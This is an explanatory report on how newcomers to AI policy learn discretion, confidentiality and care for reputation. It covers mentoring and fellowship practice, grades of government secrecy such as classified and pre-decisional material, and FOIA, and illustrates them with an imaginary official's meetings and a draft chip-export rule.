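# How newcomers to AI policy learn discretion, confidentiality and care for reputation

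## Why AI policy work depends on trust

AI policy work involves making and influencing decisions about artificial intelligence, in governments and in the companies that build it. Brundage (2024), who then managed a policy research team at OpenAI, used "AI policy" for both the study and the practice of making authoritative decisions about AI, and divided the work into research, implementation and engagement with outside groups. Newcomers, meaning people in their first few years of this work, have to learn both the subject and a set of mostly unwritten rules for handling confidential material from governments and AI companies, quoting people who spoke in private, keeping harmful ideas from spreading, speaking in public and talking about their funders. Much of this requires discretion, which means choosing not to repeat or publish something even when no law or contract forbids it.

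### Who does the work

In the United States, the White House has about 2,000 staff and sets priorities for the rest of the executive branch. Federal departments carry out policy. For example, a bureau of the Commerce Department controls exports of advanced AI chips. Congress writes the laws and the budget. Its staffers work either for a single member or for a committee, and committees do much of the detailed work on bills. State governments have smaller staffs and often move faster. Think tanks produce analysis and proposals, while advocacy groups lobby for particular outcomes, though the line between the two is blurry. *The US AI policy landscape*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes all of these as places where a newcomer might work. AI companies, also called labs, have their own policy teams. Brundage's team included people trained in political science, law, computer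 science, economics and philosophy.

Several governments also run AI safety institutes, small technical bodies that test advanced models. Britain has the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump adopted "super intelligence" as the term for AI in a September 2026 order, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British one. In November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the reporter that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The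 officials withheld their names to protect current staff from repercussions.

The AI safety part of the field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 500 people work full-time in policy, governance and advocacy, including about 50 at the European AI Office, 40 at the Centre for the Governance of AI and 10 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These figures are rough guesses from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output, and they leave out most congressional staffers who handle AI alongside a dozen other subjects. Even so, a few hundred people in about fifty organisations will often know one another or have an acquaintance in common.

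### How newcomers get in and what crosses their desks

Fellowships are among the best ways into AI policy. TechCongress, a nonprofit that a former House staffer founded after struggling with technology questions, had placed 140 technologists in congressional offices by February 2026, according to *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). One of them had hoped to work on consumer protection and was placed in the office of the Speaker of the House. Fellows report directly to a senior staffer, according to a TechCongress job posting (2026). Other newcomers arrive through policy or law degrees, election campaigns, internships or junior posts at think tanks. Some come for only a few months, like the student Genasci Smith describes in *Technology, National Security, and Public Policy*, who spent a summer in a Senate office working on issues that included AI and cybersecurity.

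An intern in Congress may spend much of the day answering phones, but promotion can be quick. 80,000 Hours estimates that a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years, so people can have a lot of responsibility before they have much experience.

In *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow*, Nickelson describes a year on the staff of Senator Ben Ray Luján. Before each committee hearing, the team spent two to five days on a briefing memo. They researched the topic and the witnesses, met constituents and interest groups, reviewed the senator's past statements, and wrote questions that would fit, with the answers, into five minutes. Nickelson, a roboticist by training, also helped draft bills, wrote oversight letters to hold companies to account, and sat in on closed-door meetings with chief executives. Most of that material is sensitive for at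 least a few days. A witness who sees the questions early can rehearse, and a lobbyist who sees a draft bill can start organising against it. Nickelson also learned how widely a few words can spread when one of the team's hearing questions caused an uproar on Twitter.

People who work on policy inside a company are in a similar position, though they see different documents. Brundage spent his days at OpenAI on meetings about research and product releases, internal memos, conversations with people outside the firm, and reading what other teams had posted on the company's chat system. Someone in that job can learn about a product well before the public does.

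### The exchange

Legislative staff, civil servants and political appointees deal with more subjects than they can study. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* explains that they rely on people they trust to help them form a view, and that becoming one of those people depends partly on knowledge and partly on being liked and trusted. In Congress, reputation and relationships often matter more than a job title. The most effective think tanks build trust with staff over time so that they can present an idea to the right person at the right moment.

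People outside government and industry have a matching need. Brundage observes that companies know the most about the state of the technology, and governments know the most about which policies are feasible and likely. Academics and nonprofit staff can look more impartial than either, but they often find things out late. A paper published in February may be less useful than the same paper published in January, because the decision it addresses has already been made. A few weeks' notice of a draft rule or a new model can determine whether anyone uses an analysis.

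Officials and companies share confidential information in return for useful advice. An official shows an analyst a draft and gets back a list of errors while there is still time to fix them. A company lets outside testers examine an unreleased model and learns about a flaw before its customers do. The party with the information takes the risk first, since nobody can take back a draft once it has reached a reporter or a competitor. In return, the other party must keep the information private and give accurate advice. An official who repeats an analyst's wrong number in a meeting will remember who supplied it. Because the other party's obligations come later and are hard to enforce, the best evidence that someone will meet them is that they have done so before. A newcomer has no such record and has to rely on someone else's, usually that of an employer or a mentor (an experienced person who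 advises or supervises them).

Some of this trade takes place under formal agreements. In May 2026 CAISI announced security testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had made with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports. Access can also disappear for reasons unrelated to anyone's conduct. The Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release. It had dropped the request by October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

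It is harder to establish how often a breach of confidence does harm, and how much. Brundage labels these views personal opinion, and 80,000 Hours writes to advise job-seekers, so these claims rest on practitioners' experience.

The trade can also be criticised for rewarding people who are already inside, and discretion that they consider good manners can look like favouritism to those left out. In September 2026 more than 25 organisations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing advanced AI models. Officials had previewed it only to selected companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that smaller and open-source developers were largely absent from those conversations, and that the coalition thinks the secrecy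 entrenches the biggest labs.

### Law, contract and norm

Laws, contracts and unwritten norms all limit what a person may pass on. Laws, such as those on classified information, bind people whether or not they agreed to them, and the state punishes breaches. Contracts bind the people who sign them. The usual contract in AI policy work is a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids sharing specified information, and breaking it can lead to dismissal or a lawsuit. Norms are not formally binding, but people who break them stop receiving invitations and having their calls returned, often with no explanation.

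One document can fall under all three, and the White House framework is again an example. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme that would give the government up to 30 days' access to the most advanced models before release, along with a classified benchmarking process to determine which models it covers. On 4 August officials went through the scheme at a closed meeting with more than ten companies. The thresholds are secret, and the White House shared the details only with the companies that attended, according to 高's (2026) article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished five weeks later.

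A briefing paper on the scheme might put the classified thresholds in an annex. An official who hands the annex to a friend at a think tank may be committing a crime. A company employee who shares only the unclassified pages breaks no secrecy law, but may well break an NDA or the confidentiality terms of an employment contract. The employee might also describe those pages to a think-tank analyst over coffee and add, "please keep this to yourself". The analyst has signed nothing and holds no clearance, so if the contents stay out of the analyst's newsletter, it is because of a norm rather than a law or contract.

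The analyst's position is the hardest of these to teach. Classified pages are marked and a lawyer can read an NDA, but the analyst has to work out what the employee expected, including whether a colleague or a boss could be told. The analyst also has to decide whether the public has a stronger claim, as the coalition that wants the framework published would say it does.

A formally voluntary rule can still be binding in practice. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the White House's approach as a system of soft compliance. The scheme is formally voluntary, but Ji thinks a company cannot refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. Norms among individuals can work similarly when one person controls access that another needs.

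### The fragile-field argument

The case for extra care in AI policy, beyond the confidentiality every profession requires, comes largely from *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, published by 80,000 Hours. The organisation is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. The article starts from the point that some failures do limited harm. Someone who writes a novel that no publisher wants, for example, has wasted some time. But in a fragile field, one person's failure can set everybody else back, and the possible harm can be as large as the possible good or larger.

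On this account, several conditions make a field fragile. It may have no settled reputation or direction, so first impressions stick. Feedback may be so poor that people cannot tell whether they are succeeding. Where experts disagree and the problem is hard to measure, outsiders judge the field by the people in it. Opponents may be waiting to use one member's mistake against all the others. The field may handle information that does harm when it spreads. Less obviously, a field is also fragile when things are already going unexpectedly well, since a random shock is then more likely to hurt than to help.

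In one example from 80,000 Hours, an enthusiast pitches a half-developed idea to every millionaire donor who might be interested and comes across as naive. The donors decline and are then less willing to meet the next person with a similar idea. The large-scale example is the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose chief executive had presented himself as a follower of effective altruism. 80,000 Hours also describes one of its own mistakes. In its early days it promoted "earning to give", taking a well-paid job in order to donate, partly because the idea brought easy publicity. Many people still think earning to give is the group's main recommendation, despite several corrections.

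According to 80,000 Hours, AI policy and strategy "might be the very riskiest that we recommend". Its legitimacy is disputed, its reputation is unsettled, success is hard to measure, and a central aim is to coordinate groups whose interests conflict. Global health is relatively safe by these standards because it is large, widely accepted and often measurable. In a separate review of government careers, 80,000 Hours adds that a harmful policy is much harder to reverse than a misguided think-tank report. A newcomer to AI policy might tie AI safety to one political camp, or give the impression that somebody has the risks under control when nobody does.

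The mechanisms are plausible and will be familiar to anyone who has watched a donor or legislator lose patience. But the ranking is a judgement, and most of the examples come from outside AI policy. One of the conditions may also be weakening. State legislatures have passed a record number of AI bills and more countries have national AI strategies, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so fewer people now need persuading that governments should deal with AI. But more attention probably also brings more organised opponents, which would leave the field fragile for a different reason.

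As a remedy, 80,000 Hours suggests working for one to three years at an established organisation that can supervise the work before taking on any high-stakes or independent project. It also advises people to show their plans to informed colleagues and to drop a plan if a significant minority expect serious harm. This guards against the "unilateralist's curse", in which the most optimistic person in a group acts for everyone. Supervision may be hard to find, since Brundage's impression in 2024 was that the field had too many junior researchers who needed guidance and too few senior ones to give it.

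80,000 Hours also doubts that its warning will reach the right people. It expects that cautious readers, who need the advice least, will be the ones who take it to heart, and one of its biggest concerns about the article is that it will scare people away from valuable projects. Brundage, by contrast, tells newcomers to expect a lot of failure, to publish informally and often, and to stop worrying about gossip, since most people are busy with their own affairs. The advice conflicts less than it seems to, because Brundage has in mind rejected papers and missed deadlines, which mostly hurt the person concerned, while 80,000 Hours is worried about errors that harm other people. 80,000 Hours also thinks the amount of caution should depend on the stakes. A few student events at a university need little vetting, while a campaign for a major change in government policy needs a great deal.

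## How mentors and fellowships teach unwritten rules

Newcomers to AI policy learn the formal rules from courses and contracts, and most of the unwritten ones from the people they work with. A fellowship or employer may provide a few weeks of induction and some reading. After that, newcomers learn by watching a mentor handle meetings, getting drafts back with changes, and being told about their mistakes, though sometimes people just stop inviting them without saying what they did wrong.

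### Why the rules are hard to teach

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but cannot fully put into words. One of his examples was recognising a face, which most people can do, though few could list the features they rely on. Similarly, an experienced analyst may sense from a change of tone that an official has stopped explaining a policy and started confiding, and will stop taking notes. If a newcomer asks for the rule, the analyst may only be able to say "use your judgement".

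Other rules are unwritten only because nobody has got round to writing them down. "Don't forward meeting notes outside the organisation" is easy to put on a checklist, but nobody will learn to hear the change of tone from one. Brundage thinks written advice from experienced people is worth some time but is no substitute for experience, because learning when to apply or ignore a tip takes longer.

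Education researchers use the term "hidden curriculum" for what students learn from the way an institution runs rather than from what it sets out to teach. The phrase comes from Philip Jackson's 1968 book on primary schools, *Life in Classrooms*, and medical educators later used it to explain why ethics lectures could fail to change how students behaved on the wards. In AI policy, a fellow might hear a talk on confidentiality in the afternoon and then, over drinks, hear a senior person repeat what a named staffer said last week. The fellow may conclude that the rule does not apply to senior people, or to entertaining stories. In *Stakeholders' perspectives on research integrity training practices*, a focus-group study of scientists, one researcher described a junior researcher's reasoning as "my supervisor does this, why I should not do this also".

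In *Situated Learning* (1991), the anthropologist Jean Lave and the learning theorist Etienne Wenger argued that people learn a trade by taking part in it, at first on the edge of the group's work. They called this "legitimate peripheral participation". It is legitimate because the group accepts the newcomer, and peripheral because the newcomer's tasks are real but limited. Apprentice tailors in Liberia, for example, began by finishing garments and learned to cut the cloth last, when they already knew how the pieces fitted together. A policy analyst might start by taking notes and checking references, go on to draft questions for a hearing, and only later speak for the organisation in a meeting.

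Lave and Wenger also described how this can fail. Some apprentice butchers in American supermarkets worked at a wrapping machine in a different room from the experienced cutters, so they could not watch the work they had come to learn. A junior analyst who writes background notes for meetings but never attends one has the same problem. Even when the process works, newcomers learn the group's habits, whether good or bad.

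### Induction, ethics training and written guides

The US House of Representatives has the most formal training of the places where newcomers often start. The House Ethics Committee requires new employees to complete ethics training within 60 days and existing staff to take an hour each year. Fellows are exempt from the training, although the committee encourages them to attend, but they still have to follow the rules. TechCongress' *How to host a fellow* tells offices that its fellows must obey both congressional ethics rules and the host office's own rules.

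Formal training is good at teaching clear rules, such as limits on gifts, and whom to ask for advice. According to the House Ethics Committee's *2026 Highlights* (2026), all communications with the committee are confidential, nobody can get into trouble for seeking advice about future conduct, and anyone who relies in good faith on a written opinion is protected from sanctions under House rules. People who ask about unwritten norms have no such protection. A newcomer who asks a contact "may I repeat this?" risks looking naive, and one mentor's approval will not stop somebody else from taking offence.

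Much of a fellowship's orientation covers how government works. In January 2026, TechCongress (2026) gave 16 fellows three weeks of orientation. They mapped the organisations that deal with Congress, studied sample memos, learned to plan a hearing and heard from former fellows. Some sessions covered the norms, culture and hierarchies of congressional offices. Advice on discretion would fit there, but TechCongress' public account does not mention confidentiality. Horizon, which also places fellows in policy jobs, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that its training ran for about ten weeks, part-time and mostly virtual, and included writing for policymakers and talks by experienced guests (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*).

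Talks by former fellows are probably the best part of an induction for learning unwritten rules, because the speakers can describe what annoyed a particular office. But speakers in a room of strangers have good reason to leave out the most instructive stories, because those involve people who still work nearby.

Written guides reach far more people, including those with no mentor, but they tend to be general. Emmy Ly, a former TechCongress intern, set out to share the "unspoken habits and expectations" of technology policy, and advises readers to choose a niche, read and write a lot, and build relationships across party lines. This is sensible career advice, but it won't help anyone decide whether to repeat a remark. Confidentiality partly explains such gaps. *Takeaways on US Policy Careers (Part 1)* summarises unrecorded talks by about a dozen policy professionals. To protect their privacy,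 the author removed identifying details and mixed in information from other sources, so readers lose much of the context that would show them when the advice applies.

### Sitting in on meetings and getting drafts back

A newcomer can sit in on a mentor's meetings to learn how long to let an official talk, how to decline a question politely and when to put the notebook away. Watching is a much worse way to learn the reasons for these choices. The newcomer cannot see what the mentor thought of saying but held back, and may copy habits that only work for someone senior, such as interrupting an official the mentor has known for ten years. Asking the mentor questions for five minutes afterwards can fix much of this.

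How much of this a fellow gets depends heavily on the placement. *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), promises weekly meetings with a mentor, weekly coaching and feedback on projects. IAPS fellows may work remotely after two weeks in Washington. At the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), each fellow on the *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* has a supervisor and attends weekly seminars in London. Horizon's fellows work entirely under the direction of their host organisations, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal Government* (2026). TechCongress does not require supervisors in Congress to check in with it during a placement. Two fellows from the same programme may therefore learn quite different rules.

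Draft review is the most precise of these methods, because the mentor responds to the newcomer's own words before they can do harm. But the newcomer has to know which drafts to show. A busy mentor may also correct the text without explaining why, so the newcomer learns very little.

Suppose a junior analyst at a think tank goes with a mentor to see Jordan Lee, an imaginary official who works on chip exports. Lee speaks freely. That evening the analyst writes a summary, forwards it to a friend at another think tank who is working on the same subject, and copies in the mentor. If the mentor had seen the draft first, it might have come back with these changes:

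| Analyst's draft | Mentor's version | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "We met Jordan Lee, who runs chip controls." | "We met a government contact." | Readers need the information more than the name. If the email spreads, Lee's boss will know who talked. |
| "Lee's team wants a stricter limit, but two political appointees are blocking it." | Cut | Few people know about the dispute, so this could identify Lee even without the name. |
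| "The draft goes to the White House on the 14th." | "We should have our comments ready soon." | The date is not public, and a company could use it to time its lobbying. Colleagues can plan without it. |
| "Lee supports our proposal." | "The contact asked for more detail on our proposal." | Lee nodded and asked a question, which may only have been politeness. |
| "Lee seems fed up and may leave." | Cut | This is a guess about someone's private plans, and it does not help with the work. |

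The mentor would also have kept even the edited version inside the think tank. Lee chose to speak to the two people in the room and had no say in whether a third person heard it. If the friend needed the information, the analyst could have asked Lee for permission to share it, or offered to introduce the friend to Lee.

Since the email has already been sent, the mentor would probably tell the analyst to phone the friend, ask them to delete it and find out whether anyone else has seen it. Deciding whether to tell Lee is harder. The analyst would lose some trust by telling Lee, but Lee would have time to prepare and would be much angrier to hear about the email from someone else. Some mentors would stay quiet if the friend had deleted the email unread, while others would own up anyway.

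A written rule could have prevented the forwarding and removed the name. But to make the second change in the table, the analyst had to know how few people were aware of the dispute, and could only learn that from someone familiar with that office. The edits also leave colleagues unable to judge how much weight to give an anonymous contact. An organisation may therefore need to keep one fuller record that only a few people can open.

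### Correction and exclusion

Newcomers can learn a lot from a private correction soon after a slip, because they still remember what happened and can ask questions. Brundage warns that people may not offer feedback unprompted, and advises newcomers to seek it out and think it over before responding. In Brundage's experience, feedback that seems wrong at first often turns out to be partly right.

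Correction can also make people hide their mistakes. Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, suggest that newcomers may be less willing to admit errors where colleagues cannot discuss them openly. The National Academies' *Fostering Integrity in Research* (2017), a report on American science, cites a study in which ethics teaching had some negative effects, particularly when students came to believe that ethical decisions could derail a career and that other researchers were unethical. A mentor who teaches discretion mainly through stories of ruined careers may get a similar result. In the example above, the damage can be limited because the analyst openly copied in the mentor, and a harsh enough reaction would discourage that openness next time.

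The harshest penalty for breaking a norm is usually exclusion. According to *Takeaways on US Policy Careers (Part 1)*, officials rely on people they trust for hiring decisions as well as policy advice, so someone who loses an official's trust can lose influence and future jobs. Exclusion is easy for the official because it protects further confidences immediately and requires no proof or awkward conversation.

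Excluding newcomers from meetings is a very poor way to teach them discretion. A newcomer who isn't invited might assume that the room was small or the agenda had changed. Even one who suspects a mistake may not know which one it was, and may overreact by avoiding officials altogether. Someone wrongly blamed for a leak also gets no chance to explain that somebody else was responsible. A mentor who knows the official can sometimes find out what went wrong and tell the newcomer, who might otherwise never learn the reason.

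### Does mentoring change conduct?

The best evidence comes from academic science, where researchers have surveyed thousands of people about their own misconduct. It is only a rough guide to AI policy, since inventing data is very different from repeating a private remark.

Anderson and colleagues (2007) examined whether mentoring and ethics training are associated with less misbehaviour among scientists. They used a 2002 survey of researchers funded by the US National Institutes of Health, to which 1,479 early-career and 1,768 mid-career scientists responded (adjusted response rates of 43% and 52%). They compared the training and mentoring that people reported with eight categories of problematic behaviour, controlling for gender, field and type of degree.

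The results depended on what the mentors taught. Among early-career scientists, mentoring about ethics, mentoring about research and personal mentoring were each associated with lower odds of misbehaviour, while mentoring about finances and professional survival was associated with higher odds. Early-career scientists who had received formal ethics training were more likely to report problems in how they handled data. Among mid-career scientists, combining separate ethics courses with ethics teaching in other courses was associated with lower odds of misbehaviour in three categories, including cutting corners. In *Lecturing on ethics leads to misconduct* (Lab Online, 2007), Anderson said that instruction makes people familiar with policies but has little effect on attitudes or later misconduct.

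The article's headline overstates the findings, because the survey could not establish cause and effect. Scientists in very competitive laboratories may both seek more advice on survival and commit more misconduct. People may also hide their misconduct, or report more of it after a course teaches them to recognise it. About half of those contacted did not reply.

Later studies found weaker effects. Gopalakrishna and colleagues surveyed 6,813 academics in the Netherlands about eleven questionable practices, such as leaving out a study's flaws, and scored each from 1 (never) to 7 (always). People who reported one standard deviation more mentoring in responsible conduct scored 0.02 points lower on average, while those who reported one standard deviation more survival mentoring scored 0.04 points higher. These differences are tiny, and neither kind of mentoring had a detectable link with frequent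 questionable practices or with fabrication and falsification. The response rate was about 21% at the institutions where the team could calculate it.

Mentoring had a clearer link with good habits. In *Prevalence of responsible research practices among academics in The Netherlands*, which draws on the same survey, responsible mentoring had the strongest association with these habits of all the workplace factors measured. The average score for responsible practices was 0.15 points higher for each standard deviation increase in mentoring. This link may be closer to the work of a policy mentor, who largely builds routines such as checking before sharing. But the association is modest and comes from a survey taken at a single point in time.

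Experiments are better at separating cause from effect. *Biomedical doctoral students' research practices when facing dilemmas* (Nguyen, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) reports two randomised trials with 630 PhD students in total. The students read short comic strips about dilemmas and chose what to do. In one strip, a student called Maria wonders whether to name the head of department as an author of a paper the head did not contribute to. Some participants also read that an experienced colleague had always done this, or that Maria's supervisor was fine with whatever she decided.

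Among students who saw no such addition, 37% chose the bad practice. On a scale from −5 to +5, where higher scores meant a stronger preference for the bad practice, the colleague's example raised the average by 0.17 points and the permissive supervisor raised it by 0.79, but neither difference was statistically significant. Plausible values for the supervisor's effect ranged from −0.38 to 1.94, so the trial does not rule out a substantial influence. Students also read only a sentence about a fictional supervisor, which is a much weaker influence than years of working for a real one.

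Overall, the evidence gives some reason to think that mentoring helps when it deals directly with conduct, but little reason to expect a large effect. Programmes that want better mentors also have little to guide them. Lacey, Haven and colleagues (2025) write in *A roadmap to good practice for training supervisors and leadership* that little is known about which training for supervisors works best.

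None of these studies covers AI policy fellowships, which would be difficult to evaluate in the same way. Cohorts are small, and people hide their breaches of confidence or never find out about them. A programme could still adapt Nguyen's method by giving fellows invented dilemmas at the start and end of a placement. This would test their judgement, but not how they act when a friend asks for a favour.

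### Missing mentors and conflicting advice

Many people get little guidance even where supervision is part of the job. In the Dutch survey, 15% of the academics to whom the question applied said they frequently failed to supervise or mentor junior colleagues well enough. In interviews and surveys for *Rethinking success, integrity, and culture in research (part 2)*, PhD students and researchers who had changed career were especially vocal about the lack of support. AI policy recruits many career changers, who may need the most help with unwritten rules and may have the fewest people to ask. Some are engineers whose previous workplaces may have encouraged them to share ideas freely.

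Newcomers with several mentors will often hear contradictory advice. Brundage recommends using social media to get discovered and receive feedback on ideas. A mentor who has spent a career around classified material might tell the same person to post nothing. Both could be right, since a think-tank analyst needs readers, while a congressional aide's posts may embarrass the member of Congress they work for. Mentors can mislead newcomers when they present one workplace's custom as a rule for the whole field. It helps to ask each mentor what a rule is meant to prevent, because a newcomer who knows the reason can tell whether the rule still applies after changing jobs.

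### Should someone write the rules down?

Some organisations have published parts of the rules. Immersive Fellowships, a science policy programme, asks participants in its code of conduct to treat one another with respect and to uphold scientific integrity and professional ethics. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has guidance on harmful information for its discussion groups. TechCongress' *About Us* page describes safeguards that go beyond congressional ethics rules, such as taking no corporate money and no policy positions, but these mostly govern the organisation itself. The public pages for the 2027 IAPS and GovAI fellowships cover pay, mentors and seminars, but not rules of conduct. Fellows may well receive such rules in a contract or handbook after they are accepted.

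The strongest argument for writing the rules down is fairness, because it is hard to justify excluding someone for breaking a rule that only people with well-connected mentors had heard. Writing them down also forces mentors to notice where they disagree, and it lets outsiders challenge rules that protect insiders from embarrassment without protecting legitimate confidences.

Mentors can reasonably object that discretion depends too much on context to write down as rules. A rule against naming officials would make no sense for a public speech, and some readers will assume that anything missing from a list is allowed. The most useful examples often involve real people, so including them would break a confidence. A leaked document about what not to tell journalists would also look bad, even if its purpose was innocent. A less defensible reason for leaving rules unwritten is that senior people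 can bend them more easily.

Written rules won't help fellows who don't read them. In *Research Integrity Attitudes and Behaviors are Difficult to alter*, a study of Norwegian PhD candidates between 2010 and 2020, only 28.8% said they knew about their department's written policies on research integrity. The National Academies report that ethics teaching has weak but positive effects and that interactive methods generally work better than passive ones, although good studies are scarce. A fellowship could therefore write down a few defaults, such as keeping notes inside the organisation and asking before sharing, and use invented cases to teach the rest. For example, each fellow could edit the summary of the meeting with Lee, then hear two mentors explain why they disagree about whether to warn the official.

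## Confidential information from governments

Governments put more of their secrecy rules in writing than fellowships do, and they mark many of the documents those rules cover. A newcomer to AI policy in the United States is likely to encounter five grades of government information.

| Grade | Example | Who may have it | Usual penalty for passing it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified | The capability level at which the White House testing scheme covers a model | People with a clearance, a signed NDA and a need to know | Prison, dismissal, loss of clearance |
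| Controlled unclassified | A company's trade secrets in a government test report | People with a lawful government purpose | Discipline at work, or prosecution where a specific law allows it |
| Pre-decisional | A draft rule | Officials, and any outsiders the agency consults | Discipline for an official, exclusion for an outsider |
| Embargoed | A finished report that goes out a day early | People who have accepted the terms | Removal from the mailing list |
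| Said in confidence | An official's doubts about a bill | The listener | Loss of trust |

### How the grades work

Executive Order 13526, which the White House issued in 2009, divides classified information into three levels by the harm officials could reasonably expect from a leak. "Confidential" means damage to national security, "Secret" means serious damage, and "Top Secret" means exceptionally grave damage. A leak does not declassify a document, so a fellow with a clearance who finds a secret document on a news site still may not discuss it.

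The Espionage Act allows up to ten years in prison for passing on national defence information, and it also applies to people who are not officials. In 2005 prosecutors charged two lobbyists at the American Israel Public Affairs Committee with conspiring to pass on secrets they had heard from officials. The prosecutors dropped the case in 2009, but a Pentagon analyst who had talked to the lobbyists pleaded guilty.

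Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy calls for protecting, even though it is not secret enough to classify. The federal rule, eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), covers how agencies designate and handle it. Its section on penalties, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Sanctions for misuse of CUI* (2016), creates no new crime. Agencies discipline staff under their existing powers and apply any penalties set by more specific laws. Under the Trade Secrets Act, for example, a federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without authority faces dismissal and up to a year in prison.

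Pre-decisional material consists of drafts and advice that a government body produces before it makes a decision. Marking a document "pre-decisional" warns readers and helps the agency refuse requests for it, but does not make leaking it a crime. The agency can still reprimand or dismiss an official who leaks it. An outsider who repeats the contents has usually broken no law.

An embargo is an agreement to hold a finished document until a stated time. It only works if the recipient has agreed, so a careful press officer asks before sending the file. Someone who hears a remark in confidence has to work out what the speaker expected, though meetings often have rules about naming speakers. Classified information stays classified even if an official lets it slip in casual conversation.

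These grades do not require anyone to hide wrongdoing. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. Federal employees can report abuses to an inspector general, but company staff have different protections.

Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, for civil servants and government contractors to make damaging disclosures in areas such as defence and international relations. The Act can also apply to someone who receives such a leak and passes it on. It would rarely cover a draft AI bill, but the Civil Service Code forbids civil servants to disclose official information without authority, even after they leave. Staff of the EU institutions have a similar lifelong duty under Article 17 of the EU Staff Regulations. The institutions can discipline them, and member states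 handle any criminal case.

### A draft rule from first comments to publication

Suppose Jordan Lee, the imaginary official who works on chip exports, is drafting a rule that would make cloud companies report customers who train very large AI models. The duty to report depends on how much computing power a customer uses. Lee wonders whether engineers could get around the rule by splitting one training run into several, and wants to ask an expert at a think tank.

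At this point only Lee's colleagues and the department's lawyers may see the text, and Lee needs their permission to show it to anyone else. Lee might only need to ask the expert a general question about how engineers split training runs, without mentioning a rule. Lee also has to be careful about asking several people at once, because the Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires open meetings and public records if the department sets up an outside group to give collective advice.

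Lee gets permission and emails two pages to the expert with a request not to share them. The expert may now discuss the pages with Lee, but should ask before showing them to anyone else, even a boss. The expert can keep making arguments they have already published, such as that computing thresholds go out of date. But if the expert suddenly published an article about split training runs, an attentive lobbyist would realize what Lee is working on. If a reporter calls, "I can't comment on that" is safer than a denial, which would be a lie.

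A leak at this stage would harm Lee most, because few people have the text and Lee's superiors may blame Lee even if the expert was responsible. Companies would start lobbying against a threshold that Lee might already have changed, and the department might drop the section or stop consulting outsiders. The expert probably wouldn't see another draft, and might never find out whether Lee suspected them.

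Next, the draft goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews significant rules, usually for up to 90 days. Other agencies can now read it. OIRA lists the rules under review on a public website, so the expert may say that the draft is under review, but not what it contains. Anyone can ask OIRA for a meeting, and the office publishes a log of who attended. A leak is now harder to trace to Lee or the expert, but it could do the draft more harm, because an agency losing the internal argument can use the publicity to reopen it.

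The day before the announcement, the press office sends the finished text to a few reporters and experts under embargo. An expert who receives it can write a reaction but not post it until the announcement. Posting early would spoil the announcement and give some companies a few hours' head start on their competitors. It would probably not change the rule or get Lee into trouble, but the press office would stop sending the expert documents in advance.

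Once the proposal appears in the Federal Register, anyone can read it, and the public usually has 30 to 60 days to comment. The expert may praise or attack it freely, and could file the advice they gave Lee as a public comment so that others can respond to it. But the earlier drafts are still confidential, so the expert shouldn't reveal that Lee first wanted a lower threshold, or boast about having closed the loophole. A leak of the old draft could still embarrass Lee, give opponents material for a lawsuit and end the expert's access. After the comment period, the department publishes a final rule and explains how it dealt with the main objections.

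### When emails to officials become public

The expert's emails to Lee are government records, and anyone can request them under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). A federal agency must release requested records unless one of nine exemptions applies. One exemption protects internal deliberations, including many drafts, for 25 years. Since 2016 agencies have generally also had to show that they foresee harm from releasing a document before they withhold it.

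Whether the exemption protects an outsider's email depends partly on who started the conversation and why. The exemption covers memos within and between agencies, and courts have often treated advice that an agency requested from a consultant as internal. But in *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to protect papers from Native American tribes that were pressing their own claims to scarce water. The comments Lee asked for may therefore stay private. An email from the same expert urging Lee to fund the expert's think tank would have a much weaker claim to protection.

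Officials can't avoid FOIA by using a private account. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that the White House science office could not exclude work emails from FOIA requests just because its director kept them in an account at another organisation. FOIA doesn't cover Congress or the president's closest advisers, though the public can request many presidential records some years after a president leaves office. Those records may include AI chatbot conversations. Dille (2026) reports in *Trump's AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records* that two senior House Democrats are pressing for records of the president's use of AI.

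Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets departments withhold material on policy they are still forming, unless the public interest favours release. EU institutions can withhold a draft if releasing it would seriously undermine their decision-making, again unless the public interest favours release.

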